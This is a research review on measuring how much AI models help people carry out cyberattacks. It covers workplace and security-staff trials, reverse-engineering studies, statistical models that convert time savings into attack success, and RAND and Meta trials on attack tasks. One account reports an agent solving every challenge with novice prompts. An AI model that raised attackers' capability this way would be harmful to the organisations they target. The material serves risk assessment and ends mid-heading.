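Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a degree after high school scored 0.548 standard deviations above those with less education. With AI, the less educated gained 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated 0.834, which cut the gap by three quarters, to 0.139. Everyone then answered questions about the case without using AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher on these than those who had not, so they had learned something from the exercise, but they still trailed the more educated users by 0.200. Most of the narrowing of the gap therefore lasted only while they had the assistant.

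Other studies found that AI helped stronger or more experienced people more, and Cruces and colleagues summarise several examples. Daniotti and colleagues examined the work of more than 160,000 software developers and found that the gains went mainly to the experienced ones, with little benefit for people early in their careers. Kreitmeir and Raschky, however, found that the gap in programming activity widened in favour of experienced developers when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT. This fits levelling better, since it suggests that losing the tool hurt the less experienced more. Otis and colleagues gave entrepreneurs in Kenya business advice from an AI model and found no clear effect on average, but those who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. Roldan found that stronger debaters gained more in a university debating competition. The meta-analysis of programming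 studies found no significant difference between students and experienced programmers.

The kind of task explains part of the disagreement. ChatGPT could write an acceptable press release by itself, so people who pasted in its answer received roughly the same grade whatever their skill. Entrepreneurs have to decide which advice suits their business and then carry it out, and those who are better at this get more from the same advice. In their review, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found that novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, while the results for complex tasks are mixed.

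Which workers appear to benefit from AI also depends on the outcome measured. In the writing trial, people with low first grades improved by one or two points on a seven-point scale when they used ChatGPT, while people with high first grades had little room to improve and did not. Both groups saved about ten minutes. Likewise, a trial of attack tasks that records only whether people succeed could find that AI helps only novices, even if it also lets experts attack twice as many targets in a day.

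## Experiments with security staff and reverse engineers

Defending a computer network takes some of the same skills as attacking one. Both sides read unfamiliar code, search through logs and account records, and pick out the few items that matter. Trials with security staff are therefore more relevant to offensive uplift than trials with consultants or customer-support agents. Most of the trials with security staff come from Microsoft, which sells the products it tested.

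### Microsoft's trials of Security Copilot

Security Copilot is an AI assistant built into the software companies use to manage accounts, devices and security alerts. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports the first trials, in which about half of 149 novices, and later about half of 147 security professionals, were randomly given Copilot. Participants investigated a simulated ransomware attack and a simulated email fraud, then answered multiple-choice questions about the attacker's scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response. Novices scored 9.67 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.15 without it, an improvement of 35%. Professionals scored 9.74 with Copilot and 9.07 without it, an improvement of 7%.

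Edelman and colleagues point out that experienced analysts have less room to improve because they start from a higher baseline. But professionals without Copilot still missed about 40% of the points, which left plenty of room. They also had only Microsoft's tools instead of their usual ones, so even the 7% improvement may overstate what Copilot adds to a normal set-up.

Novices with Copilot outscored professionals without it, but this may not mean that the tool can replace years of training. Without Copilot, novices included 5.9 of 15 key facts in their incident summaries and professionals only 4.7, so the two rounds probably differed in effort or in some other way. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that they fitted the tasks closely to what Copilot can do. Real analysts first have to work out what needs investigating.

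For *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) recruited 182 freelancers and analysed results from 181. The tasks were to explain failed sign-ins, predict the effects of security policies and diagnose problems with devices. The comparison group could search the web and use other AI tools, and a quarter of them used AI. The trial therefore measured what Copilot adds to the tools already available, and those tools are the right kind of baseline for marginal uplift.

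The Copilot group averaged 6.97 out of 11 points (63%), against 5.18 (47%) for the comparison group. Bono and Xu report this as a 34.53% improvement in accuracy. Copilot users gave 146% more relevant facts in written answers. They also scored 12% higher on multiple-choice questions, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Copilot users also took 29.79% less time "holding accuracy constant". Bono and Xu fitted a line to the comparison group's results and used it to predict how long that group would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy:

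predicted time = α + β × (average accuracy with Copilot)

The predicted time was 63 minutes, and the Copilot group took 44. This adjustment stops people who give up quickly from looking efficient. However, β comes from comparing different people, so it may not show how much one person would gain by working longer. On the multiple-choice questions, people in the comparison group who took longer scored worse, and Copilot users were 25% slower by this method.

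A later Microsoft trial tested an agent that helps administrators manage the rules on who may sign in and from where. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) found that 162 administrators were 48% more accurate with the agent and 43% faster at equal accuracy.

### An agent that sorts suspicious emails

Large organisations ask staff to report emails that may be phishing, attempts to trick the reader into giving away passwords or money. Most of these emails are harmless, and security analysts have to find the few that are not. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails. The control group saw them in random order. The second group saw first the emails that Microsoft's agent had judged malicious, and was also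 shown the agent's verdicts and reasons. The third group saw the emails in the same order as the second but did not know that AI was involved, which let Bono separate the effect of sorting from the effect of the agent's advice.

Bono calculated the headline result, that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, for a workflow the trial did not test. In that workflow, the agent closes every email it judges harmless and analysts see only the rest. In the trial, everyone went through all 25 emails. The figure also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, as was the case on the 93 real emails in the study. The gain falls to 3.1 times in a pessimistic case where 20% of the emails are malicious, the agent catches 80% of those, and 80% of its warnings are correct.

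About 83% of the improvement comes from analysts having fewer emails to read. Suppose that 12 of 100 emails are malicious, and that an analyst spends two minutes on each email and recognises 10 of the 12. Reading all 100 takes 200 minutes, or 20 minutes per malicious email found. If a perfect filter removes the 88 harmless emails, the analyst finds the same 10 in 24 minutes, or 2.4 minutes each. The analyst is more than eight times as productive without being any better at judging emails. The gain is smaller when there are fewer harmless emails to filter out, and Bono puts it at 2.0 to 2.6 times when 30% of the emails are malicious.

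Bono's measure of productivity with the agent is:

(share of flagged emails that are malicious × share of those that the analyst confirms) ÷ average time per flagged email

This formula leaves out the malicious emails that the agent fails to flag, so an agent that flagged only the most obvious ones could still do very well. Bono reports the misses separately. With an agent that was 80% accurate, the new workflow caught 70% of malicious emails and the control group caught 79%, but the difference was not significant.

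To test whether analysts trusted the agent too much, Bono planted false verdicts. When the agent labeled a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw that verdict missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. When the agent labeled a harmless email malicious, analysts who saw the verdict were not significantly more likely to misclassify it.

When Microsoft (2025) announced a product bundle that includes the agent, it advertised that analysts had detected malicious emails "up to 550% faster". This is the 6.5-fold result written as a percentage increase, so it depends on the same calculated workflow and perfect agent.

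### Live security operations centres

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's systems and responds to alerts. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) used data from live operations and found that adopting Security Copilot was associated with a 30.13% reduction in the average time to resolve an incident.

Organisations chose whether to adopt Copilot, so this figure does not isolate Copilot's effect. Those that adopted it may have been hiring staff or reorganising their teams at the same time. Bono and colleagues state that such unobserved differences prevent a causal conclusion. The result held under several modelling choices, but changing the model cannot adjust for unrecorded differences.

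A follow-up study has the same weakness. Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Live Operations*, found that adoption was associated with 22.88% fewer alerts per incident and a 68.44% lower chance that staff would have to reopen an incident. Microsoft's sales brochure *Security Copilot Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense* presents all three figures as results of using the product and leaves out the warning about causation.

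### Reverse engineering with and without a model

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without its source code. Defenders use it to analyse malware, and attackers use it to find flaws in software. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied 24 novices, who had an average of two years' experience, and 24 experts, who had an average of six. The researchers work at Arizona State University, the University of Padua and the French research institute EURECOM.

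Each participant analysed two small programs, one with a language model and one without, and the program to be analysed with the model was chosen at random. The programs resembled capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the player retrieves a hidden string, but participants only had to explain in writing how to retrieve it. They could read the code in a standard analysis tool but could not run it. Most of the available models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, and GPT-4o was the default. Two researchers graded each explanation from 0 to 8 and agreed on 98% of the individual points.

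The main outcome was the score divided by the time taken. Novices earned 0.07 points a minute with a model and 0.04 without one, an improvement of 98.55% when calculated from the unrounded rates (p = 0.03). Experts showed no significant change. The measure rewards speed as well as understanding. Someone who earns two easy points in ten minutes gets 0.2 points a minute, while someone who earns all eight in 80 minutes gets 0.1. So although the novices' rate nearly doubled, this does not mean that twice as many of them could solve the whole problem.

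Basque and colleagues conclude that novices with a model reached the experts' level, because they found no significant difference between the two groups. With 24 people in each group, the study could easily miss a real difference. Showing that the groups were equal would require an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is smaller than a limit set in advance as too small to matter. The average gain also doesn't show how widely results varied. Among participants using a model, novices made up five of the ten best performers and nine of the ten worst.

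When experts used a model, they spent less than half as long on four functions (sections of a program) that contained well-known algorithms, but at least three times as long on two functions that were specific to the program. The model was good at recognising standard code, and experts spent the time they saved on the unusual parts.

The model did the most harm when participants asked it to find security flaws. Three participants reported a buffer overflow (a flaw that lets a program write past the memory reserved for its data) where none existed, each time after the model suggested one. They spent more than three times as long as average on the functions involved. Participants who used the flaw-finding feature more tended to understand the program less well, although people who were already stuck may have used it more.

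EURECOM's summary of the study gives a much higher figure, with the model's suggestions leading people to pursue false ideas in about 20% of sessions. In the paper, 20 of the 96 explanations contained a misunderstanding, but ten of those came from people working without a model. The evidence supports the claim that models cause a rare but serious kind of error, but not that they increase mistakes overall.

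Newer models can do this task alone. In October 2026, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave the same two programs to nine models working as agents and compared them with the ten people who had earned points fastest on each program. Three models passed a test designed to rule out their being more than one point worse than those people, on a seven-point scale:

| | First program: score | Time | Second program: score | Time |
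|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 75 min | 5.5 | 47 min |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 10.5 min* | 6.0 | 11 min* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 10.5 min* | 6.0 | 11 min* |
| Kimi K3 (downloadable) | 6.6 | 10.5 min* | 6.2 | 11 min* |

*Average across the three models.

The programs' code is public, so these models may have seen it in training. Even so, the doubling that Basque and colleagues measured is probably out of date as an estimate of what a novice gains, because a novice could now give one of these models the whole task. Other models were far weaker, and two scored zero on the first program in every run. Scores also depended on how the models received the code. Gemma 4 31B, a downloadable model that runs on a single graphics processor, scored 3.2 on the first program when it had to look up the code piece by piece, and 6.8 when it received all the code at once.

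### Which skills carry over to attacks

Defenders and intruders have to read the same kinds of scripts and search the same kinds of records. With Security Copilot, novices answered questions about attackers' scripts 34% more accurately and professionals 12% more accurately. Administrators using it to investigate failed sign-ins were 47% more accurate and, at equal accuracy, 45% faster. Both sides also need to write scripts, but these trials did not test that skill, so the evidence on it comes from trials with programmers.

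Participants in the defensive trials did not have to avoid detection. A participant who followed bad advice lost a point or some time, while an intruder who does so may set off an alarm and lose access to the network. Estimates from defensive work should therefore be lowered for attacks on well-monitored networks. The time savings should also be smaller, because an intruder who moves slowly to avoid attention cannot speed up the attack by thinking faster. The reduction would be smaller if the model were also good at predicting what defenders will notice.

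Attackers also act without authorisation. Bono and Xu gave participants accounts, permission to read the relevant data and directions to the right pages, and Copilot could search the same data. An intruder has to gain access first and usually has no assistant connected to the victim's records. This difference should also lower the estimate, especially for the early stages of an attack, since an intruder who has already copied the records can give them to a model. Participants only had to understand the systems, not change them, so the trials provide no evidence about whether AI helps people carry out a plan.

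The effect of working without feedback depends on the target. Someone attacking a remote system often cannot see why an attempt failed, which makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. Estimates of uplift from studies where people can check their answers should be lowered for such attacks. However, Basque and colleagues did not let participants run the programs. An attacker with a copy of the software can run it and may quickly discover that a suggested flaw does not exist, so for that kind of attack their study probably overestimates the harm from false positives and underestimates the uplift.

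Some differences favour the attacker. A defender who misses one malicious email in five has a serious problem, but a criminal searching thousands of companies for weak targets can miss many and still find enough. Gains in sorting, like those in the phishing trial, should therefore carry over to attackers better than the defenders' error rates suggest.

Defenders also know their own systems. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a fourteen-month field study of a university's security operations centre, describes analysts combining formal procedures with local knowledge of users, systems and recurring alerts. This knowledge, which outsiders lack, helps staff perform better without AI, so studies of staff on their own networks may understate how much a model would help an intruder. Microsoft's trials of Security Copilot are less affected by this problem because participants worked in simulated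 networks that were new to them.

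## Turning a workplace effect into a prediction about attacks

Suppose a trial finds that programmers need 25% less time for a task when they have a model. To predict from this how many more attacks would succeed, an analyst has to accept five premises:

1. The tasks in the trial resemble the steps of an attack.
2. The participants resemble attackers.
3. The model helps attackers as much as it helped the participants.
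4. Without the model, attackers would have the same resources as the comparison group.
5. Time saved, or whatever else the trial measured, has a known relation to the chance that an attack succeeds.

Social scientists discuss such premises as questions of external validity. *External Validity* (2015) quotes the classic 1963 definition, which concerns the populations, settings, treatments and measurements a result extends to. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) separates this from construct validity, which fails when researchers replace the treatment or outcome they care about with a stand-in that has a different effect. An analyst who uses a workplace trial to predict attacks faces both problems, because the people and the outcome measured are different.

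### Testing the premises

Vaccaro and colleagues doubt that results from harmless tasks carry over to attacks. Attackers hide their methods and use systems in ways the designers never intended. The best reply is to compare single steps instead of whole jobs, since programmers and intruders share some steps, such as reading unfamiliar code, though not avoiding detection. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests of AI models often neglect avoiding detection too. Anthropic analysed 832 cases in which it had banned malicious users and found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations, where workplace evidence is probably least relevant.

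Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing whether a workplace task resembles an attack closely enough to stand in for it. Researchers would score tasks on 18 features, such as the expertise required and the risk of detection, and check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. The procedure in their appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, at which uplift on the workplace task accounts for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the attack.

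Differences between people are easier to correct, at least in part. In *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) explain when doctors can apply a trial's result to new patients. Every kind of patient in the new population must also appear in the trial, and the effect on each kind must be the same in both places. Researchers can then average those effects, weighting each by that kind's share of the new population. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial by the research organisation RAND, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI raised completion of the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. If those figures were exact, a population of 20% novices and 80% technical people would gain 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.6 points.

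This method cannot account for people who never join trials, such as state hackers, and it depends on knowing who gains most. A hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box showed the opposite pattern from RAND's. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that elite teams with AI agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as elite teams without them, while less skilled teams did worse with agents. The contest, with 120 teams using agents and 958 without, was not a randomised trial.

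A model may also help an attacker less than it helps an office worker because it refuses some requests. Half of the participants with AI in the RAND trial met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The biology trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) removed this obstacle by using models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Its results are therefore likely to overstate how much the protected versions help.

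How much time a model saves attackers depends on the baseline, meaning the tools they already have. Suppose a 12-hour job includes six hours of writing scripts, and a model halves that part, saving three hours, or 25%. If attackers already have a free tool that does the scripting in minutes, the model saves them almost no time. An analyst who knows which tools attackers have can leave out the work those tools already do, but only if the workplace trial recorded which part of the job the model sped up.

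Some workplace outcomes may not convert into predictions about attacks at all. ChatGPT improved professionals' business writing, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. Another organisation's count fell suddenly when a provider of free web domains shut down, which suggests that phishing was limited by the supply of domains rather than the quality of the writing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that slow adoption could also explain the figures. They cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a trial that rewards convincing writing would not measure how well an email works as a scam.

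Biology has a similar gap between outcomes. In the studies that Gupta and colleagues compiled, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks, but a laboratory trial found no significant effect on its main outcome.

### From time saved to success

Time savings are easier to convert into a prediction about attacks than grades are, because attacks often have a deadline. An intruder may have to finish before the victim repairs a flaw, and a trial participant has to finish before the session ends. If a model saves time, some people who would have run out of time succeed. Nuclear safety researchers make the same kind of calculation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has funded work on the probability that an operator needs more time for a task than is available before something goes wrong.

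Completion times usually have a long tail, with some people taking several times as long as the typical person. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of time follows a bell curve, has this shape. The success rate is then:

success rate = Φ( ln( L ÷ (r × m) ) ÷ σ )

Here L is the time limit, m is the median time without the model, and r is the time ratio. σ is the spread of times, and Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations from its centre.

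The numbers in the calculations that follow are illustrations, not estimates of real attacks. Suppose σ is 0.8, so that about two thirds of people take between 0.45 and 2.2 times the median time. The time limit is 8 hours, and the model cuts everyone's time by 25%. For a task with a 12-hour median without the model, ln(8 ÷ 12) ÷ 0.8 is −0.51, and 31% of a bell curve lies below that point, so the success rate is 31%. With the model, the median falls to 9 hours, the same calculation gives −0.15, and the success rate rises to 44%.

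| Median time without the model | Success without it | Success with it | Percentage-point difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 81% | 89% | 8 | 1.1 |
| 12 hours | 31% | 44% | 14 | 1.4 |
| 24 hours | 8% | 16% | 7 | 1.8 |
| 60 hours | 0.6% | 1.5% | 1 | 2.6 |

The 60-hour task ranks first by ratio and last by difference, or extra successes, although the model saves the same share of time on every task. A 25% saving lets people succeed who would otherwise have needed between 8 hours and 10 hours 40 minutes. Nearly 14% of people are in that range on the 12-hour task, but only 1% are on the 60-hour task. The ratio for the 60-hour task is still high because only 0.6% would have succeeded without the model.

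The choice of measure matters even more when an analyst carries a result from one task to another. Suppose a trial has produced the 12-hour result, and the analyst knows that 0.6% of people succeed at the 60-hour task without the model. The prediction depends on which measure the analyst assumes will stay the same:

| Measure assumed to stay the same | Predicted success with the model on the 60-hour task |
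|---|---|
| Risk ratio (1.44) | 0.8% |
| Odds ratio (1.79) | 1.1% |
| Time ratio (0.75) | 1.5% |
| Percentage-point difference (13.5 points) | 14% |
| Ratio of failure rates (0.80) | 20% |

Colnet and colleagues show that the right measure depends on how the treatment works. Their example for the ratio of failures is Russian roulette, which multiplies everyone's chance of survival by five sixths, however healthy they are. A model would work like this if it gave everyone who would otherwise fail the same chance of success. That is hard to believe here, because people who fail the 60-hour task are mostly much further from finishing than people who fail the 12-hour one. Colnet and colleagues generally prefer the percentage-point difference, which requires the fewest adjustments for differences between populations, but in this example holding that difference constant gives a far too optimistic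 forecast for a task that almost nobody completes. If the model mainly saves time, holding the time ratio constant is the most sensible choice.

The result also depends on σ. *InSight-R* (2025), a method for studying human error in nuclear control rooms, uses 0.28, so most operators' times fall within about a third of the median. With that value, success on the 12-hour task would rise from 7% to 34%, and almost nobody would finish the 60-hour task with or without the model. People attacking unfamiliar systems probably vary much more than trained operators, so a larger σ is reasonable, but 0.8 is a guess.

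Calculating the time ratio only from people who finish would badly understate the saving here. Among those who finish the 12-hour task within the limit, the median time is 5.3 hours without the model and 4.9 hours with it, an apparent saving of 8% instead of 25%. Estimates of task difficulty have a related problem. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR models an AI system's chance of success as a function of how long a task takes people, using only the times of people who succeeded. If many people fail, those times make the task look easier than it is.

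### Floor effects

Nearly all participants in the RAND trial failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. A result like this is only weak evidence that a model adds nothing. Suppose 160 people attempt the 60-hour task, half of them with a model that makes success 2.6 times as likely. There is a 62% chance that nobody in the comparison group succeeds. This includes an 18% chance that nobody in either group succeeds and a 44% chance that only people with the model succeed, which would make the estimated risk ratio infinite.

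Recruiting more people helps, but changing the task or the time limit can help more. In the formula, success depends on the limit divided by the median, so giving people 40 hours for the 60-hour task would produce the same success rates (31% and 44%) as giving them 8 hours for the 12-hour task. A floor effect in an eight-hour session also does not guarantee safety, since a real attacker may have weeks. Researchers who cannot extend the session can score progress on intermediate steps instead, but they have to work out what that progress implies for the whole attack.

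### Attack chains and bottlenecks

Most attacks require several steps. A widely used description by Lockheed Martin lists seven, from reconnaissance to achieving the attacker's goal. If every step has to succeed and the steps are independent, the attack's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵). If a model raises the chance for each step to 60%, the attack succeeds 7.8% of the time. Making each step 1.2 times as likely to succeed therefore makes the whole attack 2.5 times as likely to succeed.

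A trial of a single step can therefore understate the proportional effect on an attack if the model helps with every step. If the fifth step has a 2% chance of success and the model does not help with it, raising the other four from 50% to 60% still doubles overall success, but only from 0.13% to 0.26%. Even if the model made those four steps certain to succeed, the overall rate could not exceed 2%. The same ten-point gain on the fifth step alone, from 2% to 12%, would multiply overall success by six.

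Rodriguez and colleagues built their tests of AI models around such bottlenecks. They examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, chose seven typical attack chains, and considered how much time, labour and knowledge each stage requires from a human attacker. They wanted to find where AI could make a demanding stage easy. Aguirre and colleagues also recommend measuring uplift on bottleneck tasks.

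An experiment in *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much measured uplift can depend on which step of an attack is tested. It formed 20 pairs of people with similar experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. In each pair, one person chosen at random could use an AI agent. Within eight hours, all 40 people had broken into the outer part of a simulated network, so a trial of that step alone would have found no uplift. On the internal machines, 13 of the 20 people with AI found a security weakness, compared with 3 of the 20 without it, a difference of 50 percentage points. Working alone, the agent scored 76 points for its findings, compared with an average of 27 for people without AI, but it never got into the internal network.

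The two groups were still comparable at the second step because everyone had passed the first, but in most attack chains they would not be. If a model helps weaker participants pass the first step, the group with the model will have more of them at the second, and comparing only the people who reached that step will understate the model's help. Researchers can avoid this by counting everyone who started, or by starting some participants at later steps.

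Bottlenecks limit time savings in the same way. If a model speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, the new total is:

time ratio = (1 − f) + f ÷ s

If a model doubles the speed of half the work, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 of the original, a saving of a quarter. Even if the model did that half instantly, the total would fall by only 50%. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. It matters a great deal in biology, where planning an experiment faster doesn't make the cells grow faster.

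*Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (2021) calculated how long simulated attackers would take to get through a chain of steps, and found that spreading defensive effort well across the system may matter more than making a single step much harder.

### Dependent steps and retries

Multiplying the average success rates for each step gives the wrong answer if people who pass one step are more likely than others to pass the next. Suppose half of all attackers are strong and pass each of five steps 80% of the time, while the other half are weak and pass each step 20% of the time. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying gives an overall success rate of 3.1%. The actual rate is 16%, and almost all of it comes from the strong attackers.

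In this case, it matters who receives the uplift. A model that raises the weak group's success rate from 20% to 40% per step lifts the average per step to 60%, but overall success rises only from 16.4% to 16.9%. Raising the strong group from 80% to 100% has the same effect on that average, but overall success rises to 50%. A model that narrows the gap between weak and strong people on single tasks could therefore add very few successful attacks. This would change if the weak group were far larger, or if the model made weak attackers reliable enough to complete the whole chain.

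Help at one step can also affect later ones. In the RAND trial, novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave the novices basic skills and the motivation to continue. If so, later success would depend on early help.

Attackers can often retry a failed step, which raises their chance of success. If each of five steps has a 50% chance and allows three independent attempts, the chance of passing each step is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and overall success is 51%. If attackers can retry without limit or penalty, everyone eventually succeeds with or without the model, so the model doesn't raise the success rate. It still saves time, because raising a step's chance of success from 50% to 60% reduces the average number of attempts from 2 to 1.7.

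| Five-step attack, with the model raising a step from 50% to 60% | Without the model | With the model | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, one attempt each | 3.1% | 7.8% | 2.5 |
| As above, but the fifth step stays at 2% | 0.13% | 0.26% | 2.1 |
| Strong and weak attackers, both gaining ten points per step | 16% | 30% | 1.8 |
| The same people pass or fail every step | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
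| Three independent attempts per step | 51% | 72% | 1.4 |
| Unlimited free attempts | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

Retries are rarely independent or free of risk. Someone who lacks a piece of knowledge will fail in the same way each time, and a failed attempt may alert the victim. If one failure in five ended the attack, attackers who otherwise had unlimited attempts would succeed 40% of the time without the model and 53% with it. Agents reduce the effort of retrying. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models got further through simulated attacks of 7 and 32 steps when they could use more computing power, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker with only one attempt at each of 32 independent steps would need to pass each step about 98% of the time to complete the whole attack half the time.

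### What the conversion can and cannot deliver

With these corrections, workplace results can give a rough starting range. The time ratios in the workplace trials run from 0.44, for freelancers with Copilot, to 1.19, for experienced developers on their own projects. In the lognormal illustration, these ratios would change success on the 12-hour task from 31% to between 23% and 70%. On the 60-hour task, the range is 0.3% to 7%. Both ranges include the possibility that the language model makes people worse. Though wide, they are a better input than one average effect for models of overall risk, which multiply success rates by numbers of attackers and amounts of harm.

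The conversion also helps researchers decide how many people to recruit. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 31% to 44%, a trial needs about 200 people in each group. Detecting the rise from 0.6% to 1.5% would take about 1,800 in each, more than ten times as many as RAND recruited in total. A team that did this calculation in advance would probably choose an easier task or a longer time limit.

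The same method can check surprising claims. Suppose a company announces that its chatbot raises success on the 60-hour task from 0.6% to 30%. Time savings alone could explain this only if people worked five times as fast, well beyond the gains in the workplace trials. Either the claim is wrong or the model is doing something other than speeding people up, and this check cannot show which. Yu and colleagues observed a rise from 15% to 65% in a randomised comparison, even though explaining it by time savings alone would require people to work about three times as fast, which is also outside the workplace range.

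The conversion cannot predict a new ability. The lognormal formula gives everyone some chance of success without the model, however small. But a person who does not know how to begin may have no chance, however long they work, so there is no completion time for the model to shorten. An agent that carries out the whole task removes the need for that person to have the skill. In RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Anthropic's Claude Code, running the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. People with 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder ones in eight hours. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, with prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking and at a total cost of less than $20. If one of those challenges would have taken a novice 60 hours, the time ratio is below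 0.02, which no workplace trial of a chatbot would have led an analyst to expect.

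## Human trials on cyberattack tasks

Trials in which people attempt attack steps on practice systems avoid much of the guesswork of converting workplace results into estimates for attackers. The few published trials are small, and they differ most in what the researchers randomized.

### Meta's 2024 trial

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports an early trial that Meta ran to assess its Llama 3 models. Novices and experts first attempted a simulated attack with the open internet but no language model, then a different attack with a model. Each attack had several phases. The novices together completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, an increase of 22%.

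The novices had already practised on one attack by the second stage, and the second attack may have suited them better. Reversing the order for half the participants and swapping the attacks between stages would have balanced out these differences. The researchers acknowledge that the design could have biased the result and draw no conclusion about whether the model caused the increase.

They also used a log-rank test to check whether chance could explain the gap. This test compares how quickly people complete a phase in each stage, including people who never complete it. For novices the p-value was 0.34, so if the stages did not differ, a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time. For experts the p-value was 0.75. No novice completed the fourth phase in either stage, so that phase gave no information about whether the model helped them.

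### The RAND trial

In RAND's trial, which AISI commissioned, Aguirre and colleagues randomly assigned 157 participants to conditions and gave them eight hours to work on a set of capture-the-flag challenges. The trial ran between September 2025 and January 2026, and RAND published the results in May 2026. The challenges formed three complete attack chains and covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Some participants were novices, and others were technical people, a few with a background in cybersecurity.

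Only half of the participants could use AI. They used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as chatbots, so a person still had to carry out the attack. The results therefore apply to the chatbots of 2025. Sperisen and colleagues later found that an agent could solve the same challenges with almost no human help.

| Outcome | Novices | Technical participants |
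|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest attack chain | 18 points higher with AI | 5 points higher with AI |
| Completing the harder attack chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |
| Speed among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast with AI | 1.4 times as fast with AI |

The effects on completing a whole chain and the differences in speed were generally not statistically significant. Aguirre and colleagues report limited evidence that novices gained more.

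A true gain of 18 points would matter a great deal, but a trial of this size can easily miss it. If half of the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and their success rate was 30% without AI and 48% with it, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −3 to +39 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of that size, a trial would need about 110 novices in each group, or 220 in total, which is more than the total number of participants in RAND's trial.

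The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain because it combines the errors of two estimates. If there were as many technical participants as novices, and they improved from 60% to 65%, the interval for the 13-point difference between the two groups' gains would run from about −17 to +43 points. That result would be consistent with the skill-levelling that many workplace trials found, but also with a model that helped both groups equally.

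The comparison group had no AI, although by late 2025 anyone could download a capable model, so the estimates are probably larger than the marginal uplift from any one of the models tested.

#### Help with the first steps

Aguirre and colleagues call the novices' larger gains on the first questions "onboarding" uplift, which they distinguish from "execution" uplift throughout the attack. If they are right, the main risk is that people who would have given up at the start now keep going. They advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

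The same pattern could appear even if AI helped equally at every step. Suppose people have to answer each question before moving on, and AI raises the chance of answering any question from 40% to 60%.

| Question | Reached and answered without AI | Reached and answered with AI | Percentage-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| Second | 16% | 36% | 20 |
| Third | 6% | 22% | 15 |
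| Fourth | 3% | 13% | 10 |

The gap shrinks because few people in either group reach the later questions. The proportional effect grows from 1.5 to about 5 over the same four questions. Evidence for onboarding would be much stronger if AI made little difference to novices who started halfway through the chain, with the early steps already done for them.

#### Refusals

Aguirre and colleagues report that half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and that these refusals made people less efficient. About a fifth of all participants with AI needed three or more follow-ups.

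The trial cannot show how much refusals reduced uplift. Comparing participants who encountered refusals with those who did not would be misleading, because people who got further into an attack probably made more requests that a model would refuse. A fair test would randomly assign participants to models with and without these safeguards. RAND's estimates apply to the models with their safeguards in place and may be too low for a model that refuses less.

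### Why the speed of finishers can mislead

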